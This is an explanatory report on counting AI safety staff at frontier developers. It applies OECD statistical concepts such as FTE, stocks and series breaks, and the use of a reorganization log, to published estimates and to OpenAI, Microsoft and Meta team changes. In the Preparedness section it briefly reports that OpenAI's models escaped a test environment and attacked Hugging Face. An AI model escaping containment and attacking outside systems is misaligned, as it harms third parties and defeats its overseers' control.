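# Reconciling Counts of AI Safety Staff Across Reorganizations and Changes of Definition

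## What a safety headcount measures and how it breaks

An AI safety headcount is an estimate of how many people at a company work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. People are mainly interested in the headcounts of frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Some safety staff do alignment research, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities before release, write the rules on what customers may do with them, or find and ban customers who break those rules. Companies differ in which work they count as safety, and a company may change its own definition.

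Companies also rename, merge, split and dissolve teams, so counts from four successive years may measure four slightly different things. National statistical offices have the same problem whenever the definition of research and development or the official list of occupations changes, and many of their methods can be applied to AI companies.

### Why people count safety staff

One reason to count safety staff is to compare what companies say with what they pay for. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) used a rough staffing estimate and found that safety roles looked tiny beside the money going into more powerful systems. This test is appealing because employing someone costs a company more than issuing a statement of concern. But renaming a team costs almost nothing, so the test is less reliable the more renaming can change the count.

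*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes using headcount for a different purpose, as one of fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research and what follows from it. The metric covers the number and seniority of researchers at each frontier company, split by team. If AI tools let a few researchers do most of the work, headcount may fall, leaving fewer people to check what the AI systems produce. Personnel departments already hold the records, and outsiders can collect some of the data from LinkedIn.

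Even this proposal involves choices about who counts. Chan and colleagues give a trust and safety team (the usual name for staff who deal with misuse) as an example of a team that should have its own line. They leave out legal and operational staff, so a lawyer who works full time on safety commitments would not be counted. They also warn that headcount changes with funding cycles, the labor market and strategy, and that it may stay high or even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable as long as some step still needs a human. A headcount measures an input to safety work, so it is weak evidence of how much research is produced, and it becomes weaker as AI systems do more of that research.

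### What a count can rest on

The easiest method is a team-name count, in which the outsider lists every team whose name marks it as a safety team and adds up their headcounts. This requires only an organization chart, or a good guess at one, and two people who apply the same rule to the same chart will get the same answer. However, the count depends on names the company chooses. It leaves out embedded safety staff, meaning people who do safety work inside teams with another main purpose, such as an engineer on a product team who builds filters against misuse. It also includes everyone on a safety-named team, even a recruiter or a database engineer whose tasks would be the same anywhere else in the company.

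The outsider can also compile a list of individuals from LinkedIn profiles, staff pages and the author lists of research papers, and decide person by person who belongs on it. Such a list can include embedded safety staff. It is also useful after a reorganization, because someone can still look up the careers of people whose team has disappeared. But the list omits anyone without a public profile, and readers can learn little about a person's research from a title like "research scientist".

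A headcount can also be based on work, including everyone whose work meets a fixed written definition, whatever their team is called. Renaming a team doesn't change this count, since everyone's tasks stay the same. This method takes by far the most labor because someone has to write the definition, find evidence of what each person does, and decide borderline cases. In practice the methods mix, since a list of named people needs a rule for whom to include, and that rule may be based on team names or on work.

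Statisticians who count research staff faced this choice long ago. Their standard guide, the *Frascati Manual 2015* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains that counting only people whose primary function is research understates the effort, because a design and testing department may do research as a sideline, while counting everyone who spends any time on research overstates it. An OECD summary of the manual's definitions from 1994 attributes the undercount to counting only people who work in research establishments, which is even closer to the problem of counting safety staff by team name.

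### Heads, hours and dates

The OECD's remedy is to report two numbers. Headcount is the number of people who do a kind of work, each counted as one however little time they give it. Full-time equivalent (FTE) is the amount of work measured in full-time jobs, so two people at half time count as one. For research staff, the OECD manual defines it as a ratio, which for safety staff becomes:

$$\text{FTE} = \frac{\text{hours actually spent on safety work in a period}}{\text{hours conventionally worked in the same period}}$$

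By convention, a person counts as at most one FTE per year, however long their hours, so an FTE total never exceeds the matching headcount.

Headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company closes a safety team of ten full-time people, all of whom leave, and asks thirty product engineers to spend a fifth of their time on safety. Headcount rises from 10 to 30, while FTE falls from 10 to 6. The OECD manual excludes from both figures anyone who spends less than a tenth of the year on research, or about 20 working days, so that marginal contributors don't inflate the totals. Outsiders can seldom observe employees' hours, so their FTE figures nearly always include a guess about how people divide their time.

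A headcount also needs a date. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Presentation and Reporting Handbook* (2005), a draft guide for statistical agencies, distinguishes stocks, measured at a point in time, from flows, measured over a period. The number of safety staff on December 31 is a stock. The numbers who joined and left during the year are flows. The stock at the end of the year equals the stock at the start, plus those who joined, minus those who left. A team of 40 that loses 15 people and hires 15 still has a stock of 40, though more than a third of its members are new.

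Some sources that look like stocks measure something else. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in the field, cautions that job postings show the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and a single listing can lead to ten hires or none. Even an accurate annual figure could be the number of people on a given date, the average over the year, or everyone who did the work at any time during the year. The Frascati manual prefers the count on a given date, partly because the all-year total is prone to double counting. If one researcher leaves in May and a replacement starts in June, the all-year total counts two people for one post.

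### Real change and apparent change

Figures from different years are comparable only if they use the same definitions, classifications and methods. A break in series is a point after which a series no longer measures what it measured before. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) distinguishes sudden jumps caused by real events, such as a war or a new tax, from those caused by changes in measurement, such as a revised classification or a survey with a wider scope. It uses the term "series break" only for the second kind.

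The number of people doing safety work at an AI company changes when the company hires people to do it, when people doing it leave, or when existing staff take up or drop the work. The count can also change when none of this happens. The company may rename a team or merge it with another. The company or the people compiling the count may start to use "safety" more broadly or more narrowly. The compilers may also switch from LinkedIn profiles to a figure in a company document. A change is a reclassification when only the label on people or work changes and the work itself stays the same.

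A little algebra shows how the two kinds of change combine in a team-name count. Let $N$ be the team-name count and $W$ the number of people whose work meets a fixed definition of safety. Let $U$ be those among them who sit outside the safety-named teams, and let $O$ be the other people, inside the safety-named teams, whose work does not meet the definition. Then

$$N = W - U + O$$

and from one year to the next

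$$\Delta N = \Delta W - \Delta U + \Delta O.$$

Only $\Delta W$ is a change in the number of people doing safety work. If a company gives a safety name to a team of 20 who were all doing safety work already, $W$ stays put, $U$ falls by 20 and the count rises by 20. The opposite error is just as possible and probably harder to notice. If the company hires 20 embedded safety staff into its product teams, $W$ and $U$ both rise by 20 and the count does not move at all. So a flat team-name count is not good evidence that nothing happened. (The equation also assumes that the outsider knows exactly who is in each team. A new data source brings a new set of mistakes about that, which add a further apparent change.)

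Real and apparent changes in headcount often happen on the same day, because managers tend to make both in one reorganization. For example, after a research director resigns, the company might fold the director's team into a larger one under a new name, move a few members to product work and open several new positions. An outsider may learn only the new name. Even if these changes happen months apart, someone who counts staff once a year will see only their combined effect on the total.

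According to the OECD handbook, most breaks in a statistical agency's data come from the agency's own decisions, so it can warn users and, if it has the money, run the old and new methods side by side for a while. The exception is data from administrative records, where changes beyond the agency's control, including business mergers, can break a series. People who count safety staff from outside a company always lack that control, since the company defines its teams and need not tell anyone in advance when it changes them.

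They can at least mark the break. The handbook asks compilers to make it visible in every table, leave a gap in the line on a graph, explain the cause and, where possible, estimate the size of the effect. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, attaches letter codes to individual figures, with "b" for a break in the series and "d" for a definition that differs. Many small adjustments have no appreciable effect and don't need a flag. The handbook also accepts that a clean break can be better than a smooth series based on categories nobody would now defend.

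### Lab A from the outside

Lab A is a fictional AI developer with invented figures. At the end of 2023, an outsider can identify three teams whose work might relate to safety. Alignment has 30 people, Policy Research has 15, and Usage Enforcement, which acts against customers who misuse the company's models, has 45. The outsider counts any team with "safety" or "alignment" in its name. Only Alignment qualifies, so the count for 2023 is 30.

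In 2024 Lab A reorganizes. At the end of that year the only team with either word in its name is a new one, Safety Systems, which has 65 people. The outsider applies the same rule as before and gets this series:

| End of year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-name count, Lab A (invented) | 12 | 20 | 30 | 65 (b) |

The "b" follows Eurostat's practice. The outsider's rule has the same wording in all four years, but in 2024 it applies to a different team. The 2024 figure should carry a warning until someone finds out how Safety Systems relates to Alignment.

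Without the flag, the table makes it look as if Lab A suddenly got serious about safety. The count grew by 8 people in 2022, by 10 in 2023 and by 35 in 2024, a 117 percent increase in the last year. That increase alone doesn't show whether safety work at Lab A more than doubled.

The totals fit very different histories. All 35 additional people could be new hires doing safety research. They could equally have come from the 45-person Usage Enforcement team and be doing the same jobs under a new name. Some of the 30 people in Alignment may have left the company or moved to teams the rule doesn't count, in which case more than 35 people in Safety Systems came from somewhere else. The direction of the change also depends on the starting definition. Another outsider, who counted all three 2023 teams as safety teams and found only Safety Systems a year later, would record a fall from 90 to 65.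 Choosing between these accounts requires knowing what the people in each team were doing at both dates and where individual people went in between.

The compiler first audits the existing counts to learn whom each one included, then logs the reorganizations and writes a definition of safety work that does not depend on team names. Next, the compiler traces named individuals across a reorganization to see who left, who moved and what each now does. The results go into a crosswalk, a table that maps each old category to the new ones. The compiler can then use the crosswalk to join the counts into one series, state its error, and publish it in dated editions that later revisions do not overwrite.

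## What the published counts counted

Auditing an existing count mostly means answering six questions: who counted, for what date, from which source, in what unit, with what scope, and where the figures for earlier years came from.

Someone who publishes a graph in 2025 that starts in 2010 almost certainly didn't count anybody in 2010, so the early points rest on an assumption. The publication date can also mislead, because a figure often describes staffing several months earlier. If a source omits details of its count, the compiler should record the gap so that later users know which comparisons can't be checked.

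In 2022 and 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the whole AI safety field, including nonprofits, universities and government bodies. Olson's column covers four developers, and Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, gives Olson's figures. Microsoft counted its own staff in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) and in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The table applies the six questions to each count.

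| | Whole field, 2022 | Whole field, 2025 | Four developers, 2026 | Microsoft, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | about 400 | about 1,100 | about 373 | nearly 350, then over 400 |
| Who counted | McAleese | McAleese | a Bloomberg columnist | the company |
| Date | 2022 | September 2025 | by March 2026 | May 2023, end of 2023 |
| Source | staff pages, inquiries, publications, LinkedIn | team pages, LinkedIn, research output | undisclosed | internal |
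| Unit | FTE, by judgment | FTE, by judgment | full-time people | headcount, with the full-time part |
| Scope | research on existential risk from AI | technical safety, policy, governance, advocacy | "safety", undefined | "responsible AI" |
| Earlier years | straight line from founding | 2025 figure in every year | none | none before 2023 |

### Two estimates of the whole field

McAleese lists organizations, estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each and adds them up. The 2022 totals were about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical research, such as policy analysis. The 2025 totals were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, with 70 organizations on the technical list. Each estimate is what McAleese called an intuitive guess, based on the organization's team page, LinkedIn and research output rather than on measured hours.

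The guesses are probably weakest for the frontier developers, where safety staff are a small part of the workforce. McAleese read the companies' research agendas and papers and tried to include only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. This gave 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese also acknowledged that the method would miss embedded safety staff, of whom a company might have many.

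The scope widened between the editions. In 2022 McAleese counted researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The non-technical list for 2025 also includes campaigners and regulators, such as Pause AI with 20 FTEs and the European AI Office with 50. Some of this growth is real, since the European AI Office was only founded in 2024. But the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center in Cambridge, went from about 4 FTEs in the first edition to 25 in the second. A member of its staff commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about 6, did relevant work, so most of the apparent growth there came from counting people who work on other subjects.

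Readers caught other mistakes. In 2022 McAleese estimated the number of independent researchers from the authors on a research forum. A reader noticed that several of the leading authors were already counted under their employers, and McAleese then looked up every author individually. Another reader argued that the non-technical total of 93 should be nearer 55, and McAleese cut several entries, though the text still gives the total as a round 100. In 2025 the nonprofit Apart Research appeared twice on the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Two copies of the 2025 edition give different totals for active technical staff, 620 and 604, so citations of the estimate should specify the copy used.

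### Filling in earlier years

McAleese's growth graphs start long before 2022, and the two editions fill in the past by different rules. Let $F$ be an organization's FTEs in the year of the edition, $T$, and let $t_0$ be the year of its founding. The first edition assumes a straight line from one FTE at founding:

$$\text{FTE}(t) = 1 + (F-1)\,\frac{t-t_0}{T-t_0}$$

McAleese later described the rule this way, but the 2022 text starts the line at zero, which would make the early figures lower still. The second edition assumes that every organization has always had its present size, so $\text{FTE}(t) = F$ in every year from $t_0$ on. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and had 30 FTEs in 2025, so it is counted as having 30 FTEs in every year from 2010. The straight line would give it 1 FTE in 2010 and about 11 in 2015.

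Anyone can apply both rules to the technical list of 2025, using the copy that totals 620:

| Rule for earlier years | 2015 | 2016 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 figure in every year | 56 | 108 | 620 | 21% |
| Straight line from one FTE | 25 | 33 | 620 | 39% |

A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were doing research of this kind that year, which fits the straight line much better. McAleese agreed that the published figure for 2015, about 50, was too high and attributed this to the new rule. The increase from 56 to 108 in one year is also an artifact, because five organizations on the list, including OpenAI, date from 2016 and each is counted from the start at its 2025 size.

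The choice of rule also greatly changes the growth rate. McAleese reported that technical FTEs grew by 21 percent a year. A reader compared this with a guess of 30 to 40 percent for work on AI capabilities (making the systems more powerful) and took the gap to mean that safety was growing more slowly. Under the straight-line rule, the same list gives 39 percent, near the top of the capabilities range. Both rates come from a single count in 2025 and a column of founding dates, so neither measures growth directly.

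Another reader noticed that the new edition listed more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, where the old one listed fewer than 50, and that all the revisions to past years were upward. The reader suggested that with each update McAleese discovers people who had already been doing the work for years. If so, the latest edition must be missing such people too. Judging by the size of past revisions, the reader thought the current count was 50 to 100 percent too low. This most naturally means that the true technical figure for 2025 would be between 900 and 1,200.

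McAleese gave two possible reasons for the higher past figures. The new list included more organizations, and the rule for earlier years had changed. Only the first supports the reader's theory. In the table above, applying the old rule to the new, longer list gives only 33 for 2016, which is below 50. The change of rule can therefore account for the whole jump at 2016, so that jump is no evidence of newly discovered people.

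The 2025 figure may still be too low. The first edition's model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025 and the second edition found 604, and McAleese agreed that the list leaves out people who do safety research at organizations with another main purpose. But the revisions to the 2016 figure don't show how large any shortfall is. Compilers who use these estimates should keep the 2022 and 2025 totals, note their different scopes, and discard the figures for years filled in by a rule.

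### 373 people at four developers

According to Mentat, the column estimates that roughly 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of a combined staff of more than 11,000. Olson observes that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat says the counting method is undisclosed and the column does not define "safety". The total could include any mix of alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy.

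A count of full-time people leaves out part-timers altogether. It follows that

$$\text{full-time people} \le \text{FTE} \le \text{headcount}$$

and that 373, if accurate, is a floor for the other two. The gap could be wide at a company that spreads safety work across its product teams.

The counts also differ greatly between companies. Mentat puts OpenAI at around 200 safety staff and xAI at two or three. If those numbers belong to the same tally, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, and OpenAI has more than half of the total. The total would then depend heavily on how OpenAI draws the boundary around its safety staff. If a narrower definition excluded half of OpenAI's 200, the total for all four companies would drop by more than a quarter.

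The percentage is harder to interpret than the count because it also depends on how many other people the companies employ. If the four developers hired 4,000 salespeople and nobody else, the 373 safety staff would fall from 3.4 to 2.5 percent of all staff, although their work would be the same. The drop would still indicate something about the companies' priorities. Someone who tracks the number of safety staff should record the 373 safety staff and the 11,000 total staff separately, and let readers calculate the percentage.

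### Microsoft's responsible AI staff

Microsoft knows who works there and, presumably, what they do, so its figures avoid most of the guesswork. The question is their scope, because the company uses "responsible AI" for work that upholds its AI principles, which include fairness, privacy and inclusiveness as well as reliability and safety. In May 2023, Microsoft reported nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. The group included people in sales as well as in policy, engineering and research.

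A year later, Microsoft reported more than 400 people, over half of them full time. The company says the number grew by 16.6 percent in the second half of 2023, which from a base of 350 gives about 408. The growth therefore took six months, although the two publications are a year apart.

The full-time group grew much faster than the total, from 129 to more than 200, an increase of at least 55 percent. The number of part-timers fell from about 220 to roughly 200. Either a fair number of existing members switched to full-time work on responsible AI, or Microsoft changed its definition of full time. The growth in FTE depends on how much time the part-timers spend on this work, which Microsoft doesn't report. If they spend half their time on it, FTE rose from about 240 to 300, or 25 percent. If they spend hardly any, the increase was close to 55 percent.

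It is also unclear how much of the growth in headcount was new work. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) notes that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires. The existing employees may have taken on new duties or only been reclassified. At Microsoft, senior leaders pick people from their own organizations to serve as Responsible AI Champions, who help colleagues follow the company's rules. There were over 140 champions at the time of the report, and more than 50 of them had joined in 2023. The company's account of the growth doesn't separate champions from recruits, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 58 or so additional people were new to Microsoft.

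The closure of Microsoft's Ethics & Society team shows why a company might prefer a company-wide headcount to a count by team name. Microsoft moved some members to user research and design teams, then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. A count by team name would have recorded the loss of the entire team, while a company-wide headcount could still include the people who moved, provided they still worked on responsible AI.

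The Center for AI Policy, in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), doubted that Microsoft's figure of 400 people meant much. It assumed that 400 people, many of them part-time, amounted to 300 full-time equivalents, compared this with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023, and concluded that at most 4 percent of the AI workforce worked on responsibility. It also objected to the breadth of the work. The objection seems fair for one of its examples, an Excel add-in that helps users assess AI-generated code, which looks more like product research than protection against harm. Another example, research to speed up discoveries in the natural sciences, is less convincing, because Microsoft's report describes this as a goal of a program that gives outside academics access to the company's models, and the passage doesn't connect it to the 400 people.

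Microsoft's later reports put less weight on staff numbers. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists some of the groups in the company's "Responsible AI community", including its AI Red Team and Microsoft Research, but neither that description nor the corresponding one in the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2026 gives a headcount. Both reports give figures for activity. The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, and from July 2025 to June 2026 the company supported over 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. These figures can't extend the headcount series, because better tools could let the same staff complete more reviews.

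### Publications and job postings

When companies don't publish staff numbers, people count other things instead. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) counted publications. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (dating back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (dating back to 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (which starts in 2023). Finke used a language model to assign each title a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety work changed over time.

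Anthropic's share fell markedly, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke inferred that Anthropic's reputation for safety mostly dates from around 2023 and that a fresh comparison might rank it level with OpenAI. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap. Finke also acknowledged that the method's biggest weakness is treating every publication as the same amount of work, so a short blog post counts as much as a paper that took twenty people a year. Finke suggested using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors.

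One reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the program didn't search, and Finke agreed that a second version should include them. If Anthropic put more of its safety posts there over time, the safety share on its main research page would fall even if its research stayed the same. That would be a break in series in a count of posts rather than staff. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share.

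The most damaging objection was that frontier companies rarely publish research that would help others build more capable models, while many are still willing to publish safety work. Finke expected successful capabilities research to be published after about six months, but the reader disagreed. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects in a year, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the capabilities projects. Safety makes up 47 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. If the company then publishes less of its capabilities research, safety's share of publications rises even though the research hasn't changed. That share therefore can't be used to estimate the proportion of staff who work on safety, and even its trend is unreliable.

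Publications are much better for finding people, since an author list can show that a particular person was doing interpretability research at a particular company in a given year.

Job postings have a different bias. In the Epoch AI study *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research jobs made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The study reports no share for safety jobs, but growth in sales hiring would reduce that share even if a company advertised as many safety jobs as before.

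Postings also miss any team that isn't hiring. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter, found the most safety openings at Anthropic, whose Safeguards team was recruiting machine learning engineers, and none on OpenAI's Alignment team, which existed but wasn't hiring publicly. Anyone who estimated team sizes from postings would have counted zero people on the Alignment team.

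The newsletter also puts sales at around 40 percent of open roles at both companies, well above the figures from Denain and Hutcheson. The two counts may come from different dates or use different definitions of sales. Sales is surely easier to define than safety, so a count of safety postings would need at least as much care. With a fixed definition and regular snapshots, postings could show early that a company is building up a new kind of safety work.

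### Why the figures don't make one line

The published counts are about 400 in 2022, nearly 350 in May 2023, about 408 at the end of 2023, 1,100 in September 2025 and 373 in March 2026. The published figure nearly tripled between the end of 2023 and September 2025. It then fell by two thirds in six months only because the September figure is a worldwide estimate in FTEs, while the March figure counts full-time staff at four companies.

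The similarity between the 4 percent for Microsoft and the 3.4 percent for the four developers is probably a coincidence, because the two percentages were calculated differently. The Microsoft figure is a guess at FTEs, under a broad definition, divided by the company's AI employees. The other figure is full-time safety staff, under an unknown definition, divided by all employees.

Comparing only the same companies removes one difference between the counts but leaves the others. McAleese's 2025 lists have 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind and 25 at OpenAI, counting both technical and governance staff, and no entry for xAI. The total is 105, compared with Olson's 373 half a year later. Most of the gap comes from OpenAI, which goes from 25 to around 200. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported, from an earlier count by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that nearly half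 of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. If these counts formed a single series, OpenAI's safety staff would have fallen by nearly half by August 2024 and then grown eightfold between September 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI may well have hired safety staff in those six months, but a difference in definition more likely explains most of the increase. McAleese looked for teams that worked full time on technical safety and added 10 FTEs for governance. The 200 could include people who enforce usage policies or test products before release. Reconciling the two figures would require knowing how many of the 200 met McAleese's test, and neither count gives that number.

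For now, the safest comparisons are between figures from the same source that use the same counting rule. Microsoft's two headcounts come closest, but they cover only six months at one company, and it is unknown how many of the added staff already worked there.

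## Logging reorganizations and deciding whether a team continued

An event log is a table with one row for every change to the teams in a headcount. Someone who counts a company's safety staff each December can use it to check whether a jump in the total coincides with a reorganization. It is easier to record changes as they happen, because the log is hard to reconstruct once the company has taken down its old team pages.

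Each row of the log gives the date, the old and new units, the number of people affected, any change in what the team is supposed to do, any change in which executive its head reports to, the source, and whether the company disputes the account.

### Filling in a row

Most rows need two dates, one for the change and one for the first report of it. On May 17, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment, a team it set up in 2023 to work out how to keep superintelligent systems safe. According to *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks*, an agency story in Trends MENA, the company had begun moving members to other projects weeks earlier. A count dated May 1 might therefore include a team that was already losing members.

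When a team's members go to several places, the log needs a row for each destination. In October 2024 OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, which studied how well prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that the economic research sub-team would go to the chief economist and the remaining staff to other teams. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, hadn't said publicly which ones. His farewell message to colleagues, printed in the newsletter Obsolete, adds that some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team then being set up. The message mentions projects but not people, so the compiler should add a row for Mission Alignment and leave the number of staff blank. A blank means "unknown" and should not be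 counted as zero in later totals.

Changes of remit are the easiest to miss because companies seldom announce them. Meyer describes how Brundage's job at OpenAI narrowed over the years from safety testing methods and current governance questions to AGI alone, while other executives took over near-term policy. A log compiled from news of closures would omit these changes.

The source column should also record how close each source is to the event. A company statement or an internal memo is first-hand. A newspaper report based on the memo is one step removed, and websites that summarize that report add no further evidence, however many there are.

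### Types of event

Six types cover most reorganizations, and they affect the two kinds of count differently:

| Event | What happens | Team-name count | Work-based count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | a team keeps its people and work under a new name | changes if only one of the names marks a safety team | no change |
| Merger | two or more teams become one | gains or loses whole teams, depending on the new name | no change |
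| Split | one team becomes two or more | loses any part without a safety name | no change |
| Dissolution with dispersal | a team ends and its members go to various other teams | falls by the size of the team | falls by the number who stop doing safety work |
| Embedding | members move into teams with another main purpose and go on doing safety work | falls by the number who move | no change |
| Change of remit | a team keeps its name but gets different work | no change | rises or falls with the work |

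The table assumes that nobody joins or leaves the company at the same time, and that dispersed or embedded staff don't move to another safety-named team. A change of reporting line alone affects neither count, but it still belongs in the log because it may affect how independent the team is.

Dispersal and embedding look the same from outside on the day they happen. Suppose a safety team has $k$ members, all doing safety work, and the company moves them into teams without safety names, where $m$ of them continue that work. Then

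$$\Delta N = -k, \qquad \Delta W = -(k-m),$$

where $N$ is the team-name count and $W$ the work-based count, as before. If the team has ten members, the team-name count falls by 10 whatever happens next. The work-based count may fall by 10 or not at all. News reports often give $k$ and hardly ever $m$, so the compiler should log the event as a dispersal and change it to embedding only after finding out what the members now do.

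A change of remit produces the opposite error. If a company reassigns a 20-person safety team to make its chatbot more engaging, the team-name count stays the same while the work-based count drops by 20.

For Lab A, the row for 2024 is mostly blank. The new unit, Safety Systems, has 65 people and could have been formed from any combination of Alignment (30), Policy Research (15) and Usage Enforcement (45). The sizes are little help in determining which. Merging all three would give 90 people, so 25 would have had to leave or transfer. Alignment and Usage Enforcement together make 75, which is 10 too many, and Alignment and Policy Research make 45, which would require 20 new people. The event type is "unknown" until the compiler learns more.

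### OpenAI, 2023 to July 2026

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety work. After disbanding its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, it also disbanded Mission Alignment, a team that chief executive Sam Altman had announced in September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Data Phoenix, an AI news digest, gives the team's size as six or seven.

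Leadership of OpenAI's safety teams changed twice in 2026. Around March, The Information reported that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centers. In July, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left during a larger reorganization. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report of an internal memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety.

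| Date | Old unit | New unit | People | Change of remit or reporting line | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, begun weeks earlier | Superalignment | wider research teams | unknown | both leaders left | dispersal | Goldman and Kahn; Trends MENA |
| October 2024 | Economic Research, part of AGI Readiness | same team | unknown | now under the chief economist | reporting line only | Obsolete |
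| October 2024 | rest of AGI Readiness | various teams; some projects to Mission Alignment | unknown | leader left | dispersal | Meyer; Obsolete |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | various teams | 7 | leader became chief futurist | dispersal | Platformer |
| about March 2026 | safety and security teams | same teams | unknown | no longer directly under Altman | reporting line only | The Information |
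| July 2026 | safety teams; research teams | one organization for both | unknown | now under Glaese | merger at the top | Stan |

Teams logged under similar names can do different work. OpenAI's Superalignment team did technical research, while OpenAI described Mission Alignment, in a statement that Data Phoenix quotes, as "a support function" to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. A compiler who looks for the word "alignment" each December would find Superalignment in 2023 and Mission Alignment in 2024 and 2025, and might mistake them for one continuing team. When Mission Alignment closed, a count based on team names would have fallen by seven, but a count of people doing technical safety research might not have changed.

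The July merger raises a different problem, because the combined organization has "safety" in its head's title. A rule based on names, applied literally, would now count everyone in it, including researchers whose job is to make models more capable. It's better to apply the rule to the same level of the organization chart every year, and this merger may have left individual teams unchanged. Units near the top of a chart tend to be fewer and have vaguer names, while teams lower down probably come and go more often.

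Sources also differ about Heidecke's old post. Stan says that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. According to the summary of Chen (2026), *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, an executive in charge of both research and safety replaces the role. Logging posts separately from the people who hold them makes such conflicts easier to spot.

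### Microsoft and Meta

The closure of Microsoft's Ethics & Society team is one of the few cases where team sizes are known. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reported that the team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022, about five months before the closure, left only seven. An executive told the team at the time that it was evolving, with more of the work going into individual product teams.

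The log needs separate rows for October 2022 and March 2023. The first event was a dispersal that management described as embedding, and the second removed the remaining central team. Someone who logged only the closure would put the loss at seven and miss most of the change. (The difference between 30 and seven may also include people who left between 2020 and 2022, so it's an upper limit on the number who moved in October.)

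Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Reuters reported that most members would join the group that builds generative AI products and that others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said the members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. If so, this was embedding, but Meta didn't say how much of their time the work would take. In the log, this is a dispersal of an unknown number of people, with Meta's claim noted beside it.

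### The Preparedness dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The report attracted a lot of attention because, a few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

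Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the newspaper's account that responsibility now lay with senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and cyber, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. On August 18 OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness and that this was the only change to the team.

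Constantin put the denial above the original article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two sides agree that the work is divided by subject and that different people lead the parts, but disagree about whether those parts still make up a team called Preparedness.

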